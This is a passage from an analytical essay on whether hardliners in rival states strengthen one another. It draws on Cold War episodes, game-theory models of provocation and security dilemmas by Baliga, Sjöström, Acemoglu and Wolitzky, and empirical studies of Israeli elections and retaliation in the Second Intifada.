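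A few years earlier, Western firmness had helped Malenkov. Snyder writes that the failure of the Berlin blockade and the Western reaction to the invasion of South Korea strengthened him and others who wanted a less confrontational policy. A supporter of the deterrence model would expect this, reasoning that hardliners promise that aggression will succeed and lose credibility when it doesn't.

Glaser suggests a condition that may explain the difference. Moderates can survive a rival's tough policy if they persuade their colleagues that their own state's earlier aggression provoked it. Soviet moderates could plausibly argue this after Korea. But Glaser thinks moderates cannot keep making this argument unless the rival soon reciprocates their restraint. By early 1954 Malenkov had been offering restraint for months, and the Americans had reciprocated little.

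### Three inspections or eight, 1962–64

After the Cuban missile crisis, both Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to ban all nuclear tests, including those underground, but they disagreed about how many on-site inspections a year verifying a ban would require. In November 1962 Khrushchev offered three. According to Richter, Khrushchev had apparently relied on a conversation between Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the Soviet scientist Yevgenii Fedorov. Wiesner had told Fedorov that such an offer would lead to serious negotiations. He reportedly added that Kennedy would respond with eight to ten and might come down to about five. Khrushchev, however, seems to have believed that the Americans would settle for three.

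When Kennedy proposed eight inspections, Khrushchev complained to Cousins that he had struggled to persuade the Council of Ministers to accept three, and that the Americans had made him look foolish. He said he would not let that happen again. Kennedy had this kind of stalled negotiation in mind when he told Cousins that hard-liners on both sides were growing stronger.

Wiesner urged Kennedy to soften his position, but Kennedy believed Congress would not accept fewer inspections without guarantees about how the inspectors would work. Opponents of a comprehensive ban were already organizing, including General LeMay, the physicist Edward Teller, the Democratic senators Henry Jackson and Stuart Symington, and a Republican committee on nuclear testing. By May 1963 it was clear the Senate would not ratify the treaty as it stood.

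In June, within days of Kennedy's speech at American University, Khrushchev accepted a nuclear test ban that left underground testing legal. To get even this treaty ratified, Kennedy had to promise his opponents that he would speed up underground tests. He also dropped Khrushchev's proposal for a non-aggression pact in Europe because he thought it would complicate ratification.

American opponents limited what Kennedy could offer, which gave Khrushchev less to show his own critics. Hardliners in this dispute could therefore strengthen each other without quoting each other. The evidence for the American side is better, because Khrushchev's account of his trouble with the Council of Ministers could also help him press for a concession.

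The treaty strengthened Khrushchev for a time, and in December 1963 he announced cuts in troops and in the defence budget. But his claim that realists now prevailed in Washington was easy to attack. The United States was still deploying missiles under policies Kennedy had introduced in 1961, despite its large lead. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovskii, had said in February 1963 that nothing indicated the Americans had abandoned a policy of war. A year later he cited boasts of military superiority by the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and others as evidence that American leaders lacked realism.

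By July 1964 Khrushchev himself was linking crises abroad to the need for defence spending. But that summer he sent his son-in-law, Adzhubei, to Bonn to arrange a summit with West German leaders. He also reduced his commitments to North Vietnam and North Korea, and he seemed to be preparing another attempt to cut the defence budget when his colleagues removed him in October.

Richter, too, thinks that grievances at home probably mattered more than foreign policy in Khrushchev's fall, though failures abroad may have hastened it. Estimating how often foreign hostility leads to a leader's removal would require data on many leaders. The effect on Khrushchev's successors is easier to see. They ended discussion of unilateral defence cuts but disagreed about how much to spend on defence and how far to support revolutionary movements abroad. The deployment of large American forces to Vietnam a few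 months later strengthened the faction around Brezhnev, which wanted to support such movements and build up conventional forces to do so.

Glaser cites William Taubman, who argues that American policy in these years was right because Khrushchev's own policies were belligerent. After Khrushchev made threats over Berlin and put missiles in Cuba, an American president had reason to keep building missiles even without pressure from hardliners.

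### Détente and its critics, 1972–79

In the early 1970s Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon agreed to limit missile defences and strategic weapons. Each government told its people that détente was a success on its terms. Soviet leaders said that Soviet strength had made the Americans more reasonable, so they saw no reason to stop arming or helping allies in the Third World. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger expected détente to restrain the Soviet Union there. When each government acted on its own version of détente, critics of the policy in the other country could cite those actions.

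In 1974 Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which made better trade terms conditional on an explicit, public change in Soviet emigration policy. The Soviet leadership indicated privately that it would comply if it could do so quietly, very likely at Brezhnev's insistence. Senator Jackson then gloated in public and made further demands, and Moscow repudiated the trade agreement. Brezhnev's colleague Nikolai Podgorny protested that Soviet internal affairs would never be a matter for public bargaining, which seemed to criticize Brezhnev indirectly for bargaining over them.

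Something similar happened in 1977. Brezhnev declared in January that the Soviet Union would not seek strategic superiority, a statement that some in the Soviet military disliked. In March the new American president, Jimmy Carter, proposed that the Soviet Union give up half its heavy land-based missiles without a matching cut in existing American forces. He had designed the proposal partly to win Jackson's support. The Soviet leaders rejected it. When Carter went back to the terms Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford had worked out in 1974, Jackson and the Committee on the Present Danger, a conservative pressure group, opposed him.

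Soviet conduct gave Carter's critics stronger arguments. The Soviet Union airlifted Cuban troops to Angola in 1975 and to Ethiopia in 1977, and then deployed a new generation of accurate missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). Critics claimed that these missiles might soon be able to destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike, which Richter says was wrong. But the interventions in Africa were real, and the critics were partly right that détente had encouraged them, because Soviet leaders believed it had opened the way to a more active role around the world.

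Some of the critics' gains had little to do with new Soviet conduct. In 1979 Senator Frank Church, a dove, declared a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba unacceptable, partly to protect himself from a conservative campaign against him. The brigade had been there since 1962. Carter first agreed with Church and then accepted the brigade, and the affair strengthened hardline opponents of the SALT II arms treaty, which the Senate had yet to ratify.

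Kennan offers another explanation for the critics' revival. He thought Nixon's reputation as a hardliner and Kissinger's diplomacy had almost silenced them, until the Watergate scandal destroyed Nixon's authority. By 1977 the critics claimed the power to veto any agreement with Moscow, and Kennan thought they might have it. He supported the arms talks, so he was not a neutral observer. But if he was right about the timing, the critics were already gaining strength before the airlifts to Africa gave them better arguments.

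The evidence for the Soviet half of the loop is weaker. Brezhnev remained dominant throughout the decade, and Richter acknowledges that nobody has given convincing evidence that the American actions of 1977 seriously damaged Brezhnev's authority. Soviet defence spending rose steadily until 1977, through the best and worst years of détente. If hardliners had gained from each American provocation, spending would probably have risen less evenly.

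### Hardliners who lost the argument

In the early 1980s, President Ronald Reagan's military build-up gave Soviet hardliners a strong argument for more spending. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, said it would be a "serious error" not to increase the military budget. But the crisis in Poland had made civilian leaders more afraid of cutting social programmes, and according to Snyder they dismissed Ogarkov.

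Snyder thought Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the 1980s could fail if the West was too hostile. In *International Leverage on Soviet Domestic Change*, he also argued that the West could help them succeed, contrary to the conventional view. He advised the United States to avoid intense challenges, reciprocate real Soviet concessions, and bargain hard for changes in Soviet military and trade institutions.

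Gorbachev needed less reciprocity than Malenkov had. Reagan responded positively but made no real concessions to Soviet bargaining positions, and the George Bush administration did not offer to meet Gorbachev halfway until the summer of 1989. Richter attributes Gorbachev's freedom to act to Soviet economic decline and a crisis of legitimacy at home, which put the burden of proof on defenders of the old policies. Reagan's supporters believed the same events vindicated negotiating from strength.

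Gorbachev's concessions also weakened American hardliners. Glaser argues that even if officials under Reagan and Bush had still preferred intense competition, the change in American public opinion would have made their arguments for it less appealing.

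## Can hardliners provoke a conflict that neither government wants?

In the Cold War cases, hardliners usually had to win an argument at home before policy changed. Game theory suggests they can sometimes skip this step. A public provocation can start a conflict between two governments that both prefer peace, even if both know exactly what the provocateur is trying to do.

### How fear spreads

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, describe a game between the leaders of two countries, A and B. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to act aggressively or peacefully. Acting aggressively might mean buying new weapons or entering a disputed territory. A leader's payoffs are:

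| | Rival acts aggressively | Rival acts peacefully |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader acts aggressively** | −c | m − c |
| **Leader acts peacefully** | −d | 0 |

Here m is the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, and d is the larger loss from being caught unprepared. Aggression itself lowers a leader's payoff by c, which differs between leaders. Each leader knows his own c but not his rival's, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to C.

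A leader whose cost is below m is a true hawk, who acts aggressively whatever he expects from his rival. A leader whose cost is above d is a true dove, who never acts aggressively. Leaders with costs between m and d are coordination types. Like Rousseau's hunters, they want to cooperate if the other side will and to protect themselves if it won't.

Suppose A's leader thinks B's leader will act aggressively with probability p. Acting peacefully gives him −pd on average, and acting aggressively gives him (1 − p)m − c. Aggression is the better choice if

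c < m + p(d − m)

So each leader acts aggressively if his cost is below some cutoff, x, and the probability of this is x/C. In equilibrium both leaders have the same cutoff, and x/C can replace p:

x = m + (x/C)(d − m)

x = mC/(C − (d − m))

The formula holds if m < d < C. Let m = 1 and C = 6, so that one leader in six is a true hawk. If d = 3, the cutoff is 1.5, and 25 per cent of leaders act aggressively. If d = 5, the cutoff is 3, and 50 per cent do. Raising d from 3 to 5 therefore cuts the chance that both leaders act peacefully from 56 to 25 per cent, although the share of true hawks stays the same.

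The rise occurs because fear of aggression makes more leaders aggressive, which in turn gives others more reason to fear it. At d = 5, a leader with a cost of 1.5 would rather have peace, but a one-in-six chance of meeting a true hawk is enough to make him aggressive. The same is true of everyone with a cost up to 1.67. Once these leaders are aggressive too, the chance of meeting aggression is 28 per cent, which is enough to make leaders with costs up to 2.11 aggressive, and so on until the cutoff reaches 3. Each increase in the cutoff is two-thirds as large as the one before. At d = 3, each is only a third as large as the one before, so the increases soon become negligible.

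True doves keep the chain from reaching every leader. If d is greater than C, there are no true doves, and every leader acts aggressively no matter how rare true hawks are.

Baliga and Sjöström treat d, the loss from being unprepared, as fixed, but one could extend their model by assuming that alarming rhetoric raises leaders' estimates of d. The American critics of détente who warned of a Soviet first strike were in effect claiming that d was larger than people thought. Suppose such warnings convince leaders in A that d is 5, while leaders in B still put it at 3 and know that A's leaders are alarmed. The share of aggressive leaders rises from 25 to 36 per cent in A, and from 25 to 29 per cent in B, where leaders are reacting only to the alarm in A. The effect would be the same if the warnings were true, so the calculation can't show whether the hardliners who issue them are exaggerating.

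All this depends on d being larger than m, which makes the two leaders' actions strategic complements: the rival's aggression makes a leader more inclined to be aggressive. If m is larger than d, the actions are strategic substitutes, and the rival's aggression makes a leader less inclined to be aggressive, as in the game of chicken, where a driver who is sure that the other will not swerve does best to swerve. Complements correspond roughly to the spiral model and substitutes to the deterrence model.

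The two sides of a conflict may also respond differently to violence. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* cites work by Jaeger and Paserman, who found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

### When the provocateur speaks

In that 2012 article, Baliga and Sjöström add a third player, a hawkish extremist in country A whom they call a provocateur. He benefits whenever A acts aggressively, and everyone knows this. Unlike B's leader, he knows how averse A's leader is to aggression. He can only send a public message before the two leaders choose. Their example is Ariel Sharon, then leader of the Israeli opposition, whose visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000 helped set off the Second Intifada.

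The provocateur wants A to be aggressive and B to be peaceful, so he provokes B only when A's leader would be peaceful if left alone but willing to fight if he thought B would. If A's leader is already hawkish, a provocation is unnecessary. If he is so dovish that he would stay peaceful even when he expected an attack, it is useless. In both cases it would only anger B.

B's leader understands this, so he takes a provocation as a sign that A is about to act aggressively. Unless he is a true dove, he prepares to do the same. A's leader expects this reaction and becomes aggressive, which proves B's leader right. In the example with d = 5, the provocateur speaks if the cost of A's leader is between about 3.5 and 4.3. Without the provocateur, every leader of A in that range would have acted peacefully. After he speaks, A's leader is certain to act aggressively, and B's leader does so with 83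 per cent probability.

The provocateur's silence is also harmful. Baliga and Sjöström compare it to the dog in a Sherlock Holmes story whose failure to bark was a clue. If he says nothing, B's leader can rule out the leaders in A who would have needed provoking. Those leaders were peaceful, so the ones who remain are more dangerous on average. In the example, B's leader should now put the probability of aggression at 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there were no provocateur. Averaged over speech and silence, the chance that both sides act peacefully falls from 25 to 11 per cent.

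Even the true hawks in A would be better off without the provocateur, because they will act aggressively anyway and do best if B is peaceful, which he makes less likely. The provocateur himself loses if A's leader turns out to be very hawkish or very dovish, because B is suspicious even when the provocateur keeps quiet.

If the model is right, a provocation is some evidence that the other government did not already plan to attack, since nobody needs to provoke a leader who was going to attack anyway. Baliga and Sjöström apply this to the Iranian radicals who took over the American embassy in Tehran, and to the 2001 and 2008 attacks in India. The inference is safe only if the provoked side can distinguish the provocateur from his government. According to Daniel Ellsberg, American naval patrols returned to the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 with orders to provoke an attack. The North Vietnamese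 probably could not tell whether the highest officials in Washington had approved this. Baliga and Sjöström think such confusion gives provocateurs more power.

### Why governments don't ignore him

In *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), a Kellogg Insight article about this research, Baliga says that the power of provocation "lies in our response to it", but that both sides have to ignore it. If only one leader ignores a provocation, his rival may still respond to it.

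The leaders could agree to ignore a provocation, but each wants his rival to stand down, whatever he intends to do himself. A leader's appeal for calm is therefore weak evidence that he will stay calm.

A leader who does not react may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention President Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the hostage crisis in Iran. They represent this by giving B's leader an extra reward if he responds to a provocation with aggression. In the calmer example, with d = 3, half of B's possible leaders respond aggressively without the reward. If the reward is 2.5, 92 per cent do, and at least one government would break any agreement to ignore the provocateur. This is the part of the model closest to Kennedy's remark. But the leader who reacts gains the popularity, not the hardliners who urged him to.

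### When provocation fails

The provocateur has no influence if actions are strategic substitutes. Anything he said to make B more aggressive would make A's leader back down, which is the opposite of what he wants. So he stays quiet whoever leads A, and B therefore learns nothing from his silence.

A pacifist can influence the outcome in this case. If he holds a peace rally in A, B's leader expects A to back down and so becomes more aggressive. A's leader anticipates this and does back down. Baliga and Sjöström suggest Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as an example. The pacifist makes every type of leader in A worse off and every type in B better off. Kellogg Insight quotes Baliga as saying that "dovish extremist action cannot work", but his paper with Sjöström proves this only for strategic complements.

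Governments are often unsure which kind of game they are in. A small chance that B will back down encourages the provocateur, because he might get aggression from A and peace from B. But if B is very likely to back down, A's leader has little reason to be afraid, and the provocation fails.

Baliga and Sjöström found that peace may be more likely when both countries have a provocateur than when only one does. When B's provocateur stays quiet, A's leader learns that B's leader is not easily provoked. This rules out some kinds of leader who would have turned aggressive after a provocation in A. A's leader therefore has less to fear from B, and A's own provocateur has more trouble frightening him.

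This can happen, but it is not a general rule. In the example with d = 5, the second provocateur slightly reduces the range of leaders in A who can be provoked, but he also exposes leaders in B to provocation at home. The chance of peace falls from 11 to 8 per cent.

### Talking, and who should do it

Leaders can also send messages themselves. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that such talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero if true hawks are rare enough. This holds even though a true hawk would also claim to be peaceful if the claim might make his rival lower his guard.

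In their solution, each leader calls himself either a hawk or a dove before acting. Peaceable leaders say "dove" because they hope to meet others like themselves. The toughest leaders also say "dove", to take advantage of them. But a fairly tough leader, who would attack only out of fear, most wants to know what his rival will do, and he finds out by saying "hawk". If both leaders say "hawk", each learns that the other is not a true hawk, since a true hawk would have lied, and both act peacefully. If only one says it, both act aggressively. If both say "dove", peaceable leaders risk trusting each other, because the fairly tough leaders, through whom fear would have spread, have identified themselves by saying "hawk".

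True hawks must be very rare for this kind of talk to work well. If d is one and a half times C, then without talk every leader acts aggressively. With talk, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for this case gives about a two-thirds chance of peace if one leader in a hundred is a true hawk, and 88 per cent if one in a thousand is. If true hawks are common, talk fails because nobody can safely believe a rival who claims to be a dove. Baliga and Sjöström say that nobody knows how far leaders could use such messages to defeat a provocateur.

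Leaders who need support at home are less free to choose between attacking and staying peaceful. In a model that Baliga and Sjöström developed with David Lucca, citizens support a leader only if they would have made the same choice in response to the rival's action. The typical citizen is a coordination type, so a fully democratic leader loses office if he attacks a peaceful rival or stays peaceful while the rival attacks. In the model, two full democracies are more peaceful towards each other than two dictatorships, but a democratic leader reacts more aggressively than a dictator when the threat from abroad grows. The most hawkish governments are limited democracies, where a hawkish minority is large enough to keep a leader in office, so he is punished only for being too soft. Threats should therefore harden policy more in some countries than in others, and a dictatorship might provoke a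 stronger reaction from a democracy than it would show to the same threat.

The same pressures affect who can make peace. In *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005), Kenneth Schultz argues that a hawk is in a better position at home to make an offer, because voters do not suspect him of being soft on the rival. But a lasting peace also requires the rival to respond, and the rival has more reason to doubt a hawk's sincerity than a dove's.

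### Spirals, traps and cycles

Most rivalries last for years, so each side can learn from what the other does, but this does not always help. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) model two states that repeatedly face a security dilemma. A normal state wants peace with another normal state, while a bad state is always aggressive. The states take turns moving first, and sometimes one mistakes the other's peaceful move for an aggressive one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky simplify the model by assuming that each state cares only about the current round.

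Suppose each state initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is bad and misreads 5 per cent of its peaceful moves. Mutual peace is worth 1, mutual aggression is worth 0, and a state that is peaceful towards an aggressive rival gets −2. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's equations, a state then makes a peaceful first move only if it believes the chance that its rival is bad is below about 30 per cent.

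Suppose both states are normal, and B misreads a peaceful move by A. B raises its estimate that A is bad from 10 to 69 per cent and is aggressive on its next turn. A does not know that B misread its move. Although A knows that some mistake may have occurred, it still raises its estimate that B is bad to 53 per cent and becomes aggressive too. B takes this as confirmation that A is bad, and the two states stay in conflict permanently because of one mistake in the first round.

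If A could see that B had misread its move, it would have an innocent explanation for B's aggression and would keep making peaceful moves until B saw one correctly. In this version of the model, two normal states always reach a lasting peace eventually. The trap therefore requires both that B misread A's move and that A not know this. In practice, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky note, a country may not know whether its rival attributed a border skirmish to a hot-headed lieutenant or to a change of strategy. By the same reasoning, a hardliner's unauthorized act could start a trap if the other side mistook it for government policy.

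Forgetting can also end a conflict. In a third version, each state remembers only the rival's latest opening move. Early in the relationship, an aggressive move is strong evidence of a bad rival. Later, mistakes have had so many chances to start a conflict that being in one is only weak evidence of that. A normal state then tries peace again, which lasts until the next mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare these cycles to the civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives in Colombia, which broke out repeatedly from 1851. The worst of them ended after the two parties signed a power-sharing agreement in 1957, arranged by hardliners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez.

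Reducing mistakes reduces conflict only modestly. With the numbers above, states try for a new peace every six rounds and spend about 16 per cent of the time in conflict. If they misread only 1 per cent of peaceful moves, that share falls to about 12 per cent. Conflicts start less often, but each apparent act of aggression is more convincing, so states wait 26 rounds between attempts at peace. In Kydd's one-off model, by contrast, tragic spirals become rare as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that conflict disappears only if the initial mistrust also falls towards zero.

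A leader may sometimes be able to break a spiral of conflict with a gesture that is hard to misread. Nelson Mandela made such a gesture during the 1995 Rugby World Cup when he wore the jersey of the South African team, which many people had associated with apartheid. International organizations might also help by showing each side how the other has interpreted its actions.

### Where hardliners gain nothing

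None of these models contains the whole loop. Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur can change what both governments do, but he does not gain office or money from it, and the game ends before he could use either. In their model with Lucca, citizens can remove a leader who was too soft, but the model doesn't follow his successor. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the rivalry continues for generations, but each state is a single actor with no hardliners or moderates inside it.

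In these models, a provocation in A can therefore harden B's policy without strengthening any hardliner in B. If the provocation also brought hardliners to power in B, B's next leader would be more likely to be a true hawk. A's leaders would then have more to fear from the start, and even a small provocation could have a large effect.

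## What do election data and survey experiments show?

Votes and polls can show whether hardliners gain support from a foreign threat, a question that Baliga and Sjöström's models leave out. The closest measurements come from Israel, where elections are frequent and the number of attacks varies greatly between towns and months. Most of the attackers belonged to Palestinian armed groups, not to the forces of a rival state, so the results may not apply to rivalries between governments.

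### Attacks and the Israeli right

Berrebi and Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism*, found that an attack in a locality within three months of an election raised the right bloc's share of the two-bloc vote there by 1.35 percentage points. In an evenly split town, that would give the right a lead of 2.7 points. Deaths closer to the election had a stronger effect. Because voters might already have been moving right before the attacks, Berrebi and Klor used differences in where and when attacks happened to isolate their effect.

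Deaths also changed votes in places that had not been attacked, but not always in the same direction. In left-leaning localities, a local death helped the right, while deaths elsewhere helped the left. Since few localities suffered attacks, Berrebi and Klor concluded that terrorism polarized the electorate. A hardliner who campaigns on attacks in other towns may therefore lose support in left-leaning places.

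In *On Terrorism and Electoral Outcomes* (2006), Berrebi and Klor used a model of reputation to predict that support for the right would rise after periods of heavy terrorism. Israeli opinion polls strongly supported this. The model also predicted more terrorism under left-wing governments than under right-wing ones, and they reported that this held for the three governments between 1990 and 2003 to which the theory applied. In the 2004 working paper that preceded the article, they had reported the pattern for three of the four governments in the period.

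If armed groups attack more when moderates govern, and the attacks bring hawks to power, they are helping their enemies' hardliners. But part of the pattern could arise by chance. If the left tends to win elections after quiet periods, attacks will probably rise afterwards as they return to their usual level. For the same reason, they will probably fall after the right wins in a violent period. Berrebi and Klor chose statistical methods to allow for the effect of earlier attacks on election results, but with only three or four governments, it is hard to rule out chance.

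As armed groups in Gaza improved their rockets after 2001, more Israeli localities came within range, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014), in *Terrorism and voting*, compared localities inside and outside the range and found that the right's vote share was 2 to 6 percentage points higher inside it. They concluded that the threat of an attack alone changes votes.

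Elster (2019) disagrees in *Rockets and votes*. Using elections between 1999 and 2015, she measured the severity of rocket fire by the number of property damage claims in each locality. Rocket fire that led to an additional thousand claims raised the right bloc's vote share by about 4 percentage points. The effect was stronger for recent attacks and for localities under fire for the first time, and it came from actual rocket fire rather than the threat alone.

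The studies may disagree because the localities within range are also the ones where rockets land, which makes it hard to separate the effect of fearing an attack from the effect of experiencing one. The distinction matters because rival states threaten each other far more often than they attack. If Getmansky and Zeitzoff are right, a weapon might help hardliners in the state it threatens even if nobody uses it. We can learn little about the effect of a speech or a new missile from election results in towns under fire if Elster is right.

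These studies also don't show that hardliners had to cite the attacks to gain support, so their results are equally consistent with the loop and with the view that hardliners gain because the threat is real. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare places with similar attacks but different amounts of hardline campaigning about them.

### More votes for the right, softer policies

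A larger vote for the right need not lead to a harder policy. In research listed in the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's bibliography *Terrorism and Political Violence*, Eric Gould and Esteban Klor studied voting and opinions about territory. They found that local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, especially in groups that traditionally lean right. Attacks beyond a certain number had the opposite effect.

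Israelis nevertheless voted more for right-wing parties after attacks. Gould and Klor argue that this happened because those parties had themselves moved to the left. A centrist voter whose views haven't changed may switch to a right-wing party if its programme moves closer to those views. In Gould and Klor's account, terrorism moved Israeli politics as a whole to the left, even as the right gained votes.

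If Gould and Klor are right, votes for the right are not enough to show that the loop is operating. Hardliners can gain support, the second link in the loop, without policy hardening, the third. A party that wins by giving up part of its old programme is also less hardline than it was, even if its name and leaders are the same. A researcher therefore has to measure what parties propose and what they do in office, as well as their votes.

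Their result concerns opinions about giving up territory, which are separate from decisions about military retaliation, so it does not mean that attacks make Israeli policy conciliatory in general. A government could offer more land in a settlement while responding to attacks with more force. Their threshold also suggests that moderate and very heavy violence can have opposite effects.

### Does violence answer violence?

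Each side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict tends to describe its own violence as a response to the other's. Researchers tested these claims using daily counts of deaths in the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. By January 2005, more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis had died.

Jaeger and Paserman (2008), in *The Cycle of Violence*, tested whether recent deaths on one side help predict deaths on the other, after accounting for the other side's own recent deaths (a relation called Granger causality). They found that Israel reacted to Palestinian violence but found no evidence that Palestinians reacted to Israeli violence.

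Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher, in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, counted rockets as well as deaths and used a longer data series. They found that Palestinian rocket fire increased sharply after Israel killed Palestinians. The probability that Palestinians would kill at least one Israeli also rose, although the number they killed did not.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as violence. A rocket that lands in a field is retaliation, but it does not appear in a count of deaths. In a VoxEU column, Jaeger and Paserman had left non-lethal violence to later research. Deaths are an especially poor measure of Palestinian intentions because Israel restricted Palestinians' movements and stopped many attacks, and some attackers changed their minds or blew themselves up too early. Israel's army had a unified command and could act quickly. Palestinian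 groups and individuals often acted separately, so their reprisals took longer and were harder to detect.

Even with deaths as the only measure, findings about who retaliated depend on the statistical method. Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock reanalysed Jaeger and Paserman's data in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada* and concluded that both sides retaliated.

| Study | Measure of Palestinian violence | Israeli reaction | Palestinian reaction |
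|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and Paserman | Israeli deaths | Yes | None detected |
| Haushofer and colleagues | Israeli deaths and rocket fire | Yes | Yes, in rocket fire and in the probability of killings |
| Asali and colleagues | Israeli deaths | Yes | Yes, but slower and much weaker |

Jaeger and Paserman estimated how Israel and the Palestinians each reacted to deaths on each of the previous 14 days. If Israel did not react, a result as strong as the one they found would occur about 4 per cent of the time. For the Palestinians the figure was 23 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent limit for counting a result as evidence of a reaction.

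A study can fail to detect a reaction that did occur. Jaeger and Paserman estimated that each Palestinian death eventually led to 0.25 Israeli deaths (standard error 0.15) and that each Israeli death led to 2.19 Palestinian deaths (standard error 1.15). The estimated Israeli reaction is much larger, but the two estimates are about equally uncertain relative to their size.

Asali and colleagues argue that 14 days is too many, because estimates for days when nothing happened can hide a real reaction on a few other days. When they used eight days, the figure for the Palestinians fell from 23 to 7 per cent. They then dropped the days with the weakest estimated effects and found a clearly significant Palestinian reaction.

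That last step makes a positive result too easy to get. Suppose that none of the 14 days has any real effect, that the estimates are independent, and that a researcher keeps only those larger than their standard error. Four or five estimates will usually remain by chance. A joint test of them will then find a "significant" reaction about half the time, instead of the intended one time in twenty.

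Their better evidence comes from models in which they kept all 14 days. No Israelis died on 81 per cent of the days in the sample, and no Palestinians on 39 per cent. Standard methods work poorly with so many zeros, some of which came from truces. In a model designed for counts with many zeros, the figure for the Palestinians was about 1 per cent. In another such model, which treats deaths as signs of an underlying level of aggression, it was 8 per cent for the Palestinians and 16 per cent for Israel. So even the Israeli reaction, which is accepted in all three studies, is not clear in every model.

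Asali and colleagues also used simulations to check Jaeger and Paserman's original test. When there was no real reaction, the test wrongly detected one in about 9 per cent of samples for Israel and 11 per cent for the Palestinians, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Asali and colleagues blame this flaw for the test's failure to find a Palestinian reaction, but a high rate of false positives cannot by itself explain a missed reaction. The flaw casts more doubt on the Israeli result, which was only just significant. A second set of simulations, which did not rely on the same assumptions, supported a reaction on both sides.

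Golan and Rosenblatt disputed the work of Haushofer and colleagues, arguing that deaths in the conflict do not follow the bell-shaped distribution that the standard tests assume, and proposed transforming the data. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2011) maintained in *Reply to Golan et al* that both sides retaliate. On balance, the evidence favours retaliation by both sides, and it is strongest when rockets are included.

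### How much the retaliation feeds itself

Asali and colleagues measured how strongly each side reacts by estimating how many people it would eventually kill for each death it suffered if the other side did not strike back. Their estimates are 1.28 Palestinians killed for each Israeli death and 0.086 Israelis killed for each Palestinian death.

Multiplying the two effects gives the strength of the whole cycle. One Israeli death leads to 1.28 Palestinian deaths, and the reaction to those leads to about 0.11 further Israeli deaths, so each round is about a ninth the size of the one before. That ratio is far below one, the threshold for unlimited growth in Richardson's arms race. On these figures, retaliation made the conflict deadlier but could not alone have sustained more than four years of killing.

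The calculation covers only deaths, so it leaves out Israeli house demolitions, curfews and closures, to which Palestinians may also have reacted. It also averages over periods when the two sides may have reacted very differently. If violence brings more hawkish leaders to power and they change policy years later, that effect would not appear in a model that includes only the previous 14 days.

The response to an attack also seems to have depended on who carried it out. Jaeger and Paserman (2006), in *Israel, the Palestinian Factions and the Cycle of Violence*, found that Palestinian deaths rose after attacks claimed by groups associated with Fatah, the ruling party, but found no such relation after attacks claimed by Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad or other factions. They suggest that this may reflect the factions' organization and their positions on negotiating a two-state solution. The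 result doesn't fit the idea that the most hostile group on one side always provokes the strongest reaction from the other.

Haushofer and colleagues suggest that psychological biases lead people on each side to underestimate how much of the other's violence is retaliation, and therefore their own part in continuing the conflict. Jervis's spiral model describes a similar failure by each side to see its own part in a conflict. The death counts cannot confirm this explanation because they record the two sides' actions, not their beliefs.

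### Palestinian opinion after Israeli violence

Hardliners strengthen one another only if Palestinian hardliners gain as well as Israeli ones. Jaeger and Paserman (2008), in *The Struggle for Palestinian Hearts and Minds*, linked a series of Palestinian opinion polls to data on deaths. They found that Israeli violence increased support for more radical factions and made attitudes to the conflict more radical, but the effect disappeared within 90 days.

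There is evidence from both sides of the conflict that violence by one side helps the other's hardliners. Because the effect is brief, it may have almost no lasting consequences unless an election follows soon. A poll can return to its old level in three months, but a party that wins an election during those months may govern for years. Berrebi and Klor's estimate of 1.35 points also comes from attacks in the three months before an election.

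These polls measured support for factions, but radical Palestinian groups can act without an election. Higher support may bring them recruits or money, or put pressure on more moderate leaders. The polls alone can't show whether this happened, or whether later Palestinian attacks came from the groups that had gained support.

### From armed groups to rival states

Results from the Second Intifada apply better to rivals that shoot at each other than to those that only threaten to. Governments deal with each other mainly through speeches, sanctions, deployments and negotiations, and seldom exchange enough violence to study day by day. A government can also usually be held responsible for its forces, while several armed groups with different aims may claim attacks in the same conflict.

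There is some evidence that words alone can lead to violence, but it too concerns an armed group. *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians* examines how the jihadist group ISIS and governments reacted to each other. ISIS responded strongly to hostile statements by governments, mostly by attacking civilians. The attacks were most severe two days after a statement and continued for another two weeks. ISIS also attacked civilians in response to military and other physical action, but its response to words was larger. ISIS had no moderates competing with hardliners for votes, so the study can't show whether the statements changed who held power.

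Michael Colaresi's 2004 article *When Doves Cry* found that leaders who made cooperative gestures towards a rival state were more likely to lose office if the rival did not return them. Domestic opponents can portray such a leader as naive or weak. This supports Kennedy's complaint that stalled negotiations strengthened the hardliners, and it resembles what happened to Malenkov in 1953 and 1954. But a leader who loses office isn't necessarily replaced by a hardliner, and leaders who make gestures that are unlikely to be returned may already be in trouble at home.

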